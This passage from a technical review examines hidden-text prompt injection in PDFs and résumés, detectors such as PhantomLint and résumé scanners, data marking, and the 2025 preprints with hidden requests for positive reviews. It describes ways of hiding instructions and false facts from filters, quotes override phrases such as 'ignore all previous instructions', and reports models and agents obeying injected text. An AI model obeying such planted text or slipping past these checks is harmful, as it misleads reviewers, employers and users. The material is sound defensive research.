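Here r is 971/973, or 99.8%, and f is 78/1,946, or 4.0%. Suppose that 1% of files contain an attack, which is roughly the rate for hidden text in résumés. Out of 10,000 files, the detector would catch all or nearly all of the 100 that contain an attack. It would also flag about 397 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 20% of its alerts would be true. This share is low, even with the same error rates as in the test, because there are 99 harmless files for each one with an attack, whereas the test set had two.

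The 20% figure depends on which harmless files a team receives. The hybrid was 95.9% accurate on the pairs, which means it made 79 or 80 errors there, and only two were missed attacks. So at least 77 of its 78 false alarms came from the matched controls, and at most one came from the clean originals. If all of a team's harmless files resembled the controls, only about 11% of alerts would be true, whereas most would be true if the files all resembled the clean originals. Nobody knows where real documents fall between the two, because every file in the benchmark is synthetic.

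Whether 397 false alarms are too many depends on what each alert triggers. They use some computing time if each one starts another automatic check, but they do a lot of harm if each one gets a job applicant rejected.

### Scanning the file's structure

A structural scanner checks a file for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, regardless of what the words say. Liu and Ming's scanner reads a PDF's objects, drawing commands, layers and font tables. It flags replacement text, text that paints nothing, switched-off layers, ambiguous reading order and fonts without proper Unicode information. It could flag the ActualText that changes "six" to "nine" in the library notice without any information about closing times.

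Each of its rules triggers on the test file for the extraction gap it was written to find. This checks that the rules work as intended, but it is weak evidence of how they perform on files made by other people. The more useful results come from two collections of ordinary PDFs, 5,000 from the web and 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming call a finding high-confidence if the feature directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of their 25 gaps. The label doesn't imply that someone meant harm. The table converts their rates to files flagged per 10,000.

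| Kind of finding | Web, any | Web, high confidence | Academic, any | Academic, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | 46 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden text | 48 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| Reading order | 153 | 0 | 308 | 0 |
| Font decoding | 24 | 24 | 681 | 681 |

The font rule flagged 6.81% of the academic papers, or about 320 of them. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings at random, and all were harmless fonts without a ToUnicode map, mostly in papers typeset in TeX. A conference that rejected every flagged submission would reject about one paper in fifteen because of the software used to typeset it.

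Even so, these findings have some value, because an extractor may still guess the characters wrongly. Liu and Ming therefore recommend comparing a flagged paper's text with its rendered page before deciding anything.

Reading-order findings never count as high-confidence, because ordinary columns and tables look the same to the scanner as a deliberate reordering.

The low rates for hidden text may not apply to collections with many scans. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent" and names metadata, accessibility features and scans with OCR as sources. Since searchable scans normally contain invisible text, a rate under half a percent among web PDFs means either that few were searchable scans or that the rules allow for scans. Anyone screening an archive made up mostly of scanned letters should measure the rate there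 before relying on this one.

The programme committee of the security conference that accepted the paper also objected that the scanner's rules are rigid. A team can't adjust them to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, as it could with a detector that produces a score. The committee added that a PDF may contain one of the gaps and still be safe to give to a model.

### Extractors that remove hidden text

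Some software removes suspicious text during extraction instead of raising an alert. OpenDataLoader advertises that it filters hidden text, off-page content and invisible layers. When Liu and Ming tested it, it removed text of almost no size, text of no height and text on switched-off layers. It left in the other eight kinds of hidden text in their catalogue: white, transparent, clipped, covered, squeezed to almost no width, placed beyond the page, and two kinds that paint no letters.

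OpenDataLoader lists text beyond the page among the things it filters. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings, or the filter may cover only some ways of placing text off the page. A team that relies on this feature should test it by putting a known string in each place where text can be hidden.

OpenDataLoader also made errors that did not involve hidden text. It returned the wrong words from a file with a false ToUnicode map, and it returned text in the wrong order from two of the three reading-order files.

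Silent removal also discards the evidence, so nobody learns that, for example, a supplier sent an invoice with a hidden paragraph. If the extractor recorded what it removed and where it was on the page, someone could investigate.

### Comparing the text with the drawn page

A render-extract comparison doesn't need a rule for each way of hiding text. It draws the page, reads the picture with OCR and looks for extracted words that the picture lacks. Murray's PhantomLint does this for PDFs and web pages in six steps:

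1. Divide the document into blocks of text.
2. Search each block for phrases that resemble instructions to a language model.
3. If a block contains such a phrase, find the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
4. Draw that area as an image and run OCR on it.
5. List the words in the block that the OCR didn't return.
6. Report any suspicious phrase that overlaps with those missing words.

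If T is the set of words in the block, O the set that OCR returns and S the set of suspicious words, PhantomLint in effect reports

S ∩ (T \ O),

which is the text that both looks like a prompt and is missing from the picture.

Suppose the white line on the library notice contains a request for a positive review instead of mentioning parking. The second step flags it because "give a positive review" is one of PhantomLint's ten default phrases. The wording needn't match exactly, since a small language model compares meanings. OCR finds no text on that part of the page, so PhantomLint reports the whole line.

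The area read by OCR has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere. If the notice also quoted the request in ordinary black type, OCR of the whole page would return the words, and the hidden copy would seem visible.

OCR can also read text that people can't see. Tesseract, the engine that PhantomLint uses, can read type that is one shade off white on a white page. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, because otherwise the comparison would treat this hidden text as visible.

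Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files covering different ways to hide text | 26 | Found the hidden prompt in all 26 |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3 alerts, all false |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | Found at least part of the prompt in all 113 |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | No alerts |

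The three false alarms are about 0.09% of the conference papers, and all came from OCR failures. Two involved characters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved a long passage that the authors had deliberately set in very small type. At this false-alarm rate, if 1% of files contained a hidden prompt and PhantomLint found them all, more than 90% of its alerts would be correct.

The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and PhantomLint's second step looks for much the same phrases. A hidden prompt with unusual wording was less likely to turn up in his search and is less likely to trigger the tool. The results for the conference papers have no independent check either. Murray chose those papers because the organisers had reported finding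 hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts by then, or the tool may have missed them.

The phrase check saves time because OCR runs only on suspicious blocks, but it also causes the tool's largest gap in coverage. "Parking is free on Fridays" doesn't resemble a prompt, so PhantomLint never compares it with the page. It also misses a hidden list of skills or a false figure in a contract. Without the phrase check, the comparison would catch all of these, but PhantomLint would have to run OCR on everything and would report every OCR error.

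PhantomLint looks for extracted words that are missing from the picture, but not for words in the picture that are missing from the extracted text, so it would ignore the poster that says "No food indoors". It also doesn't check word order, so it would pass a table whose columns were extracted in the wrong order.

The conference papers took an average of 68 seconds each on a 2021 laptop. In the other collection of real documents, which included many short CVs, the average was 44 seconds.

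### Two detectors for résumés

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, both of which hireEZ now uses. They wanted to find hidden data as well as hidden instructions, so they couldn't start with a list of suspicious phrases.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) begins with the appearance of the text and considers its meaning afterwards. It runs four tests on each piece of text:

- **Size:** the type is smaller than about 4 points.
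- **Colour:** the text is too close in colour to its background. HCD treats the red, green and blue values of each colour, which run from 0 to 255, as a point in space and measures the distance d = √(Δr² + Δg² + Δb²). Black on white gives about 442, and white on white gives 0. The limit is 15.
- **Variance:** the drawn area is almost uniform, with a standard deviation in pixel brightness below 3.0.
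- **Ink:** less than 1.5% of the drawn area differs from the background.

The first test relies on the size of the text element in the file. The last two measure the drawn page, so they can also catch text that is transparent or never painted, even when its declared size and colour look normal.

About 2% of résumés fail at least one test. HCD sends only the suspicious excerpts from these to a language model, which decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate AI screening or an accident of layout. HCD flags the résumé if the model classifies any excerpt as an attempt. On the library notice, the parking line would fail the colour test, but the model would probably dismiss it because it has nothing to do with hiring. To detect it, a library would have to ask the model a different question.

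The language model is also vulnerable, because the excerpt it reads could include an instruction to classify that excerpt as harmless.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) gives a vision-language model pictures of all the pages and all the extracted text, and prompts it to identify text that isn't visible in the pictures and judge whether someone seems to have hidden it on purpose. VDA has no rules about size or colour. In principle, it can detect replaced words as well as hidden ones. If a résumé shows "two years' experience" but its text layer contains "ten", HCD doesn't flag the mismatch, because the type is black and of normal size. VDA could report it, because the model is given both versions.

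Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, on 83,277 résumés. Both produced a result for 62,029 of them, and at least one failed on the remaining quarter or so. Most failures were VDA requests that timed out, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to unusually long résumés. A team that uses a detector like VDA needs to decide how to handle files that get no result.

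The researchers then reviewed some of the results by hand. They confirmed a case only if the text was in the file, a person couldn't easily see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

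When the detectors agreed, they were right every time. HCD's mistakes mostly involved decorative text, pieces of watermarks, and odd headers and footers. VDA's were mostly hallucinations, in which the model labeled plainly visible text as hidden.

Scaling up the samples gives an overall precision of 86.1% for HCD, or (517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793, and 92.7% for VDA, or (517 + 41) / 602. Together, the two detectors found an estimated 724 real cases, of which HCD caught about 94% and VDA about 77%.

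The number of cases both detectors missed is much harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues infer that misses are rare because the sample of 100 unflagged résumés contained no cases. But by the formula used earlier for canaries, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 3.7%, or about 2,260 of the 61,151 résumés, three times as many as the detectors found. The overlap between the detectors suggests a far smaller number, about 13, if they missed cases independently. Their misses probably aren't independent, because hidden text that is hard for one detector to find, or that lies outside the page text, is likely to be missed by the other too. The true number could be anywhere in this range, and a larger sample of unflagged résumés would narrow it down.

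The costs are easier to compare:

| | HCD | VDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Time for 10,000, one after another | under 4 hours | about 69 hours |
| Cost for 10,000 | $1 | $134 |

HCD is cheap because its four tests run on the team's own computer and the language model reads only a few lines from a few résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving VDA each page separately with that page's text, and stopping at the first suspicious difference. This would reduce the timeouts but might require more requests.

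### Checking 10,000 academic papers

Some checks are much faster than others, which suggests running a fast one on every file and a slow one only on the files that the fast one flags. Liu and Ming recommend their scanner as the fast check. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while drawing the pages with Poppler and reading them with Tesseract took over 20 seconds on the same computer.

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 papers to check, one after another. With 0.3 and 20 seconds as round figures, the choices look like this:

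| Plan | Papers sent to OCR | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 0 | 50 minutes |
| OCR on every paper | 10,000 | about 56 hours |
| Scanner, then OCR on high-confidence findings | up to 687 | under 5 hours |
| Scanner, then OCR on any finding | up to 1,002 | about 6.4 hours |

The third plan adds 3.8 hours of OCR to the scanner's 50 minutes, at 20 seconds for each of 687 papers. That count is the sum of the high-confidence rates for academic papers, and the real number may be slightly lower because one paper can have several kinds of finding. Fonts account for 681 of the 687, so nearly all the OCR time is spent checking TeX papers that are almost certainly harmless. On web PDFs, where font findings are rare, about 100 files in 10,000 would need OCR.

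The third plan saves about 51 hours compared with running OCR on everything, but it examines a paper further only if a rule flags it. It would miss a new way of hiding text that no rule covers, although OCR might well have exposed it. It would also miss metadata and zero-width characters, because the scanner doesn't look for them and comparing the page text with the page image wouldn't reliably catch them either.

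Changes in reading order would also pass, because the scanner never marks them as high-confidence. The fourth plan sends these papers to OCR, which takes another hour and three quarters of computing and helps only if the comparison checks word order.

Both steps miss some problems. If a figure in a paper contains an instruction as part of the image, the scanner won't normally flag it, and a comparison that looks only for extra extracted words won't report it. An instruction printed in ordinary black type creates no mismatch, so the publisher still needs a classifier that reads the words.

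The second step can clear a paper that the first step correctly flagged. Suppose a paper shows "six" but has "nine" in its ActualText. The scanner flags the paper with high confidence, and the publisher compares the drawn page with text from PyPDF, which ignored ActualText in Liu and Ming's tests. Both contain "six", so the publisher clears the paper. If the publisher then sends the original PDF to a service that uses ActualText, the model receives "nine".

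## Making the filter and the model read the same text

The publisher in the last example could have avoided the problem by sending the model the text it had checked instead of the original PDF.

### Converting the file once

The design that follows from this uses one converter and one saved copy of its output:

1. Store the original file where neither the model nor its tools can open it.
2. Convert the file once, with a fixed version of one parser, and finish any cleaning, such as removing page headers or invisible characters.
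3. Save the result and calculate its hash.
4. Run the filter on the saved result.
5. If the filter approves it, recalculate the hash, stop if it has changed, and otherwise build the model's input from the saved result alone.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's bytes. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two texts with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that the filter and the model received the same text. In the earlier notation, X_model(D) = X_filter(D), so coverage holds even if the original file is odd or the parser reads it badly.

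The team should log this hash with the original file's hash, the converter's version and settings, and the filter's verdict. If someone later questions a summary, the team can find the exact text behind it. The original file's hash wouldn't be enough, because two parsers can return different text from the same file.

The team also has to send the result as text. If it uploads a file, even a new and clean PDF, the provider parses it again and may produce different text. In the library's audit record, the email route is close to the right design because the filter and the model receive the same PyPDF text. The upload form screens PyPDF's text but then sends the original PDF to a provider, so the model may read text that the filter didn't screen.

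The filter can still use the original as extra evidence, because coverage only requires it to receive at least everything the model receives. The converter can record the colour, size and position of each passage in a separate file that only the filter receives, so that the filter can detect that the parking line was white.

### How later steps can break the guarantee

The hash covers the saved text, but other software often changes that text before the model receives it. For example, a RAG system divides documents into short pieces called chunks. Liu and Ming point out that this step may split a hidden passage or merge it with other text.

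Chunking can also change the meaning of honest text. Suppose the library's rules include the sentence "Staff must refuse the following requests" and then a list. If a chunk begins with the list, the model reads the requests without the instruction to refuse them, although the filter approved a document that had both. If the filter instead checks each chunk separately, it may approve two chunks that are harmless alone but form an instruction when the search returns them together. A second check on the assembled input, just before it goes to the model, would catch both problems as far as the filter can recognise them.

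Search can also return text that the filter never checked. If the library converted its shared folder in January and installed the filter in March, the January text is still in the collection. Each chunk should be stored with the hash of the converted document it came from, so the software can reject chunks from documents with no recorded approval.

Retries are a common way for the original file to reach the model. When the converter times out on a long contract, for example, the software may try a second parser or attach the original PDF, because a programmer wanted to avoid error messages. The second parser's output is a new version of the text, so it needs its own screening and hash. Attaching the original PDF skips the filter.

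An AI agent can cause the same failure with its tools. If a user asks it to check a table, it may write a program that opens the original PDF with a different library, and the output reaches the model without passing through the filter. Telling the agent not to open the file is weak protection, so the first step removes its access to the original. Web links in the converted text need similar care, because an agent that follows one reads an unscreened page.

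Agents also read text from sources other than documents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, includes instructions planted in file names, archives and program output as well as in files. A filter that checks only uploaded documents doesn't cover those other sources.

### Hidden text that both layers accept

Even if every step works, the filter and the model may both read text that no person can see. In Liu and Ming's tests, PyPDF and PDFMiner both returned all eleven kinds of hidden text, along with the wrong words from a false ToUnicode map. A team that used either parser for both the filter and the model would have perfect coverage, but the hidden text would still reach the model. Running both parsers and accepting only text that appears in both outputs wouldn't help with these files, because the hidden text appears in both.

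The filter may still recognise a hidden command, but it is unlikely to catch the parking line. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that the parser's version of a file may matter more for security than the version the user sees, because the parser determines what goes into the prompt. Converting the file only once gives the filter and the model the same text, but that text may still differ from what is on the page.

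Liu and Ming want document services to enforce a rule about which differences between the text and the page are legitimate, and to block any that nobody has reviewed. They accept some differences, since an accessibility description can be useful without appearing on the page. They doubt that fixing extractors one at a time will be enough, because a new extractor can follow the PDF standard and still bring back the same ambiguity.

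### Four kinds of conversion

A team can remove much of the hidden text by choosing a different kind of conversion. No published study seems to compare the main options on the same documents, so most of the losses in this table are inferred from how each conversion works rather than taken from measured error rates.

| Conversion | What it removes | What can still get through | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
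| Extracted text | Anything that exists only as a picture | Most hidden and replacement text | Words in images, charts, much of the layout |
| OCR of rendered pages | Text that leaves no mark on the page, replacement text, metadata, attachments | Very faint or tiny text that OCR can read | Link addresses, accessibility text, some characters, table structure |
| Page images | The same as OCR | Very faint or tiny text that the model can read | Link addresses, accessibility text, exact characters |
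| Rebuilt file | Whatever the new file leaves out | Anything copied from the old text layer | Signatures, form fields, formulas, tracked changes |

**Text extraction** is fast and usually gives exact characters, which matters for names, amounts and account numbers. It can also include text meant for accessibility, such as the ActualText for an ornamental initial. Extraction suits ordinary digital documents that have passed a render-extract comparison. The team should hold a file back if a page shows a paragraph but the extractor returns almost nothing, or if the comparison finds extracted words that aren't visible on the page.

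**OCR of rendered pages** removes the white line about parking, text on switched-off layers and false ActualText, but it is much slower and introduces its own errors. If OCR misreads the library's invoice total of $1,280 as $1,230, the filter and the model receive the same wrong number, so the hashes match. For invoices and contracts, the team can also extract the file's text, compare the amounts and hold the file if they differ.

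OCR also keeps only a link's visible words, so the model would receive "House rules" without the web address. A table may become a list of words unless the software recognises rows and columns. If the user's question depends on a table, the team should check the converted table against the page before relying on the answer.

The drawn page isn't a perfect reference either, because PDF engines can draw the same file differently. Liu and Ming found 154 groups of test files on which engines disagreed, and in 82 of them only the appearance of the page differed. A person may therefore see words in their viewer that the team's renderer leaves out. The team can avoid this mismatch by showing users the pages its own renderer drew instead of opening the original file in another viewer.

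**Page images** let the model use charts, stamps and layout that OCR would lose, but they give a weaker guarantee. Matching hashes show only that the filter and the model received the same picture. If the filter uses OCR and the model reads the image directly, the model may recognise words that the filter doesn't. The team should shrink the images to their final size before screening and keep them within the provider's limits, so that the provider has no reason to shrink them again. It should also send them as images rather than as a PDF, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe extracting text from PDFs in addition to using the page images. Pages with print too small to read at the final size need another kind of conversion.

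A rebuilt file is useful when employees or older software need a document they can open. The safest method is to render each page as an image, place the images in a new PDF and add a new text layer with OCR. This leaves out the old text layer, metadata, comments and attachments. But the new file has no valid digital signature, and it lacks the headings and reading order that help people who use screen readers. A rebuilt spreadsheet loses its formulas. If the task needs any of these lost features, the team should hold the file, or keep the original for people and give the model only the converted version.

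Some software rebuilds a document by copying its text and formatting into a new file. This keeps more of the structure, but it can also copy hidden text.

### A rendering service that changed at 120 pages

Gemini 3's web chat provides the strongest test of rendering in a commercial product. It exposed none of the 25 extraction gaps in one-page files. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the test page.

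| Pages | Replacement text, of 3 | Hidden text, of 11 | Reading order, of 3 | Font decoding, of 8 | Total, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

The results up to 80 pages are consistent with a service that reads page images, but the results at 120 pages look like text extraction. The change happened somewhere between those lengths, without any notice to the user in the chat. At 120 pages, the chat exposed more gaps than the 12 that Gemini's API exposed with one-page files.

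Liu and Ming suggest that the service may switch methods to save money, because rendering and reading images costs more as the number of pages rises. They couldn't inspect Google's software to confirm this, and a limit on how many images the model can accept would explain the results equally well.

A team that runs its own conversion can avoid the problem without knowing its cause by rendering every page of every file and refusing files that are too long. It shouldn't fall back on text extraction for long files, because an attacker can easily make a document longer.

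### When to hold a file

Quarantine means keeping a file away from the model until a person or a slower check has cleared it. Whoever reviews the file needs the drawn page and the converted text side by side, since the page alone may look normal. A team could begin with rules like these:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The converter fails, times out or returns nothing from a page with visible words | Hold the file and don't send the original |
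| The file has a password, or an attachment that the team can't convert | Hold it, or leave out the attachment and tell the user |
| Replacement text or hidden text adds to or contradicts the page | Hold it for a person to review |
| A scan has invisible text that matches the picture | Accept it |
| A font has no ToUnicode map | Convert the file with OCR, and hold it only if that fails |
| OCR and extracted text give different amounts | Hold it |

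Under these rules, most structural findings are reasons to look again, which is also how Liu and Ming treat their scanner's findings. Barach, who built the résumé filter ResumeShield, recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them. ResumeShield gives each document a risk score from 0 to 1 and labels it suspicious at 0.30 and malicious at 0.70. Barach chose the score's weights himself, without fitting them to real résumés, and advises users to adjust them.

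### Marking document text as data

A file can pass every check above and still contain an instruction, perhaps in ordinary black type that the filter reads but fails to flag. As a further defence, developers can mark which part of the model's input came from the document and ask the model not to follow any instructions there. Researchers call this spotlighting or data marking.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, describes a simple way to mark outside text. Each piece has a marker before and after it, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow any instructions between the markers. In the hacking challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the organisers added a random ending to the markers so that attackers couldn't guess them. They also replaced every space in the outside text with a short random string, which marked the whole passage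 and not only its ends.

Marking has to fit the single-conversion design, because it changes the text after the filter has approved it. The team should log the hash of the unmarked text and use a marking method that a program can reverse exactly. The team also has to remove any copies of the markers from the document, because a copy could close the marked section early and make the rest look like the operator's own words. This should happen before the filter runs, rather than after as in ResumeShield, because deleting a marker can join the words on either side into a new phrase.

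### What ResumeShield's zero means

Barach tested ResumeShield on 104 short synthetic résumés, 72 with an instruction and 32 without. The instructions were placed in nine ways, including white text, comments, invisible characters and plain visible text. Half used well-known wording, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filter. An attack succeeded if the screening model followed the instruction, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100 or moved the applicant into the top category.

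He then switched parts of the defence on and off. He calls the markers around the résumé, and the line telling the model not to follow instructions between them, the "fence".

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing phrases that look like instructions | 61.1% |
| Removing text that a browser wouldn't show | 33.3% |
| All three filters, including one for unusual characters | 16.7% |
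| Fence alone | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The 16.7% is 12 of the 72 attacks. Barach explains that these were paraphrased instructions that the filters didn't recognise. This is plausible, because a filter that searches for particular phrases will miss other wordings.

The zero is a different kind of result because Barach didn't use a language model. His screening model is a short program that sets aside the fenced text and the operator's instructions, then searches the rest for commands. If it finds one, it gives the applicant 100 points. Otherwise, it scores the fenced text on merit. With the fence in place, nothing is left to search, so no instruction in a résumé can succeed, and the result would be zero however many résumés were tested.

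The 100% without a defence also depends on the simulator, which follows every command it recognises outside the fence. Real models follow injected commands less consistently. In the résumé-screening tests in *LongPIBench* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 11% to 76% of the time, depending on how the attacker worded the instruction, and attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 18% to 98% of the time. Both models gave the attacker's preferred result 5% of the time with no attack.

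Barach acknowledges most of this. He writes that a real model would sometimes obey fenced text, and he calls tests on real models the most important next step. But he maintains that the ranking should hold on real models, with the fence more effective than the filters. That doesn't follow either, because his filters stopped 83% of the attacks, and a fence would have to stop more than that on a real model to do better. If attackers always paraphrased, the threshold would fall to 67%, because the filters would stop only 24 of 36 attacks.

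*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal analysis of any marking that a program can reverse. For every way a model could react to unmarked text, another possible model reacts the same way to the marked version. Marking is therefore secure if the model obeys nothing inside the markers, but the proof has to assume this. Only tests on actual models can show how close that assumption is to being true.

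### Data marking on real models

Several groups have run such tests, mostly on agents that use tools. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measures attacks that tamper with the user's task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests instructions in tool results. Nguyen and colleagues put markers naming the source around everything their command-line agents read, and followed each block with a reminder not to obey it.

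| Test | Model | Successful attacks, unmarked | Successful attacks, marked | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% | 5% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% | none |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% | 10% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 27% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 12% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 41% |
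| | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Average of five models | 58.2% | 25.7% | 56% |

None of these comes near 83%, or even 67%. The tests used different tasks and attacks from Barach's, so they don't prove that his filters would do better than a fence in résumé screening, but they show that a team can't assume the fence will provide most of the protection.

The largest reduction needs to be interpreted with care, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately tested their defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where undefended agents often failed. Across their whole benchmark, the average attack success rate without a defence was 19.6%. For four of the five models, they also tested marking on only seven of the ten tasks, so the averages compare slightly different sets of tasks. Marking also lowered the rate at which some agents completed their real tasks, by 18.3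 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plainer prompts sometimes worked better than markers. In the same tests, the average success rate fell to 14.3% when the researchers put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only that task, and repeated the rule after each thing it read. In *Tool Result Parsing*, repeating the user's request worked better than marking on all three models, with success rates between about 12% and 17%.

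Training can also help. Nguyen and colleagues compared two Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, which were trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 55% less often on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model and 74% less often on the larger one. A team that uses a closed model through an API can't add this training itself, but it may benefit from any similar training the provider has done.

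The closest test to Barach's setting used real models to screen résumés, but with a warning instead of markers. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one line telling the model to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. They report that this reduced successful attacks by 10.1% but increased false rejections of honest applicants by 12.5%. The effect varied widely between models. The attack success rate fell from about 95% to 32% on GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, and from about 46% to 39% on Qwen3 8B without reasoning.

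Marking is still worth using because it adds so few tokens. Barach's fence and its instruction add about 55 to each prompt. Marking belongs behind the filter, as one more obstacle for instructions that get through.

### Why marking can't stop a false fact

All these defences depend on the model telling orders apart from information. It should ignore "recommend this applicant" inside the markers, but it has to use the rest of the document to do its job. A hidden line claiming ten years' experience is information, so even a model that follows the markers perfectly will count it as part of the résumé. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on cleaning documents for professional use, likewise criticises spotlighting for giving the model no useful signal when the planted text looks like ordinary content.

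*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) shows that models can respond differently to falsified content and to direct attempts to override the task. The study planted text in technical documents that models used to produce compliance records. On GPT-4o, override attempts succeeded in 30% of trials and falsified content succeeded in all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted four other kinds of attack in at least 95% of trials, including every override attempt. The average success rate of all attacks against it was 10.7%, higher than those four kinds could account for, so falsified content was probably its weak point too.

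Mu and colleagues found something similar with hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. On Qwen3 8B without reasoning, the hidden text succeeded in 81.2% of cases, and the warning about cheating reduced that only to 77.5%. Some of the hidden text also contained direct orders, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of false facts.

Zhang and colleagues classified over 90% of the hidden text they found in résumés as data injection, so false facts are the more common problem in at least one real setting. To keep such text from the model, a team has to remove it during conversion or catch it by comparing the converted text with the visible page. If the false claim is visible, the filter, the model and the person all read the same words, and someone has to check whether they are true.

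## Hidden instructions in submitted manuscripts

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, who score it and recommend whether to accept it. A reviewer who is short of time may upload the PDF to a chatbot and ask for a review. The model can then receive text that is invisible on the page, and the organisers can't filter the file first because they don't know about the upload. The library had the same problem with staff who used a public chatbot without telling anyone.

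### The preprints of July 2025

Some authors seem to have counted on this. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported in July that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden requests for good reviews. All 17 were on arXiv, a large preprint site, and most were in computer science. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University.

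Each request was one to three sentences long and appeared in white or extremely small type. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that some were at the beginning of a paper and others in the middle or at the end. One became visible if the reader highlighted the text or switched to a dark background.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases on July 7 and found 18 such preprints, which fall into four types:

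| Type | Preprints | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A positive review, in two cases with no negatives mentioned |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper for its contributions, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of these |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Praise for four listed strengths, and only trivial weaknesses such as formatting |

The same searches on four other preprint sites and a search of published papers through Google Scholar found nothing. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound because authors could hide text in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

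An associate professor at KAIST who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it was due to appear. KAIST said that it had not known about the practice and would draw up guidelines on AI. The paper's acceptance doesn't show that the hidden text worked, because the reviewers may have received a different version from the public preprint, or may not have used AI.

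### The defence that the text was a trap

A Waseda professor defended hidden instructions as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the hidden text affects only reviewers who break the rules.

Lin replies that a real trap would expose AI use without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a different paper. All 18 preprints contained instructions that would help their authors if followed. Praise is also poor evidence of AI use, because human reviewers write positive reviews too.

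*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, includes an interview with an author who had hidden a self-serving instruction in a manuscript. The author pointed out that obvious traps are weak because a reviewer who sees the chatbot return nonsense will work around them. The interviewer replied that the hidden text could ask for something the reviewer wouldn't notice, such as a made-up citation.

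In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested two such traps. One hidden request told the model to replace certain Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and GPT-4o did so in 78% of its reviews. The other asked it to mention an irrelevant theorem, which it did in 35%. The Cyrillic letters end up in the submitted review only if the reviewer copies the model's text, while the theorem might also appear in a review written from the model's notes. Authors who wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have tried a trap like these without asking for a better score.

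Lin's view of the authors softened between versions. In July 2025, Lin called the practice research misconduct and argued that the wording showed an intent to manipulate. In the July 2026 version in *Communications of the ACM*, Lin calls it a questionable research practice, a lesser category, and doesn't judge anyone's intent. The later view fits the evidence better. The wording shows whom the hidden text would help, but many of the papers used nearly identical sentences, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. The wording also can't show which co-authors knew about the hidden text.

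### Tests on AI reviewers

A hidden request helps an author only if the text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the changed review affects the decision. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports the journal *Nature*'s caution that it was unclear how often models acted on such text. Several groups have since tested this.

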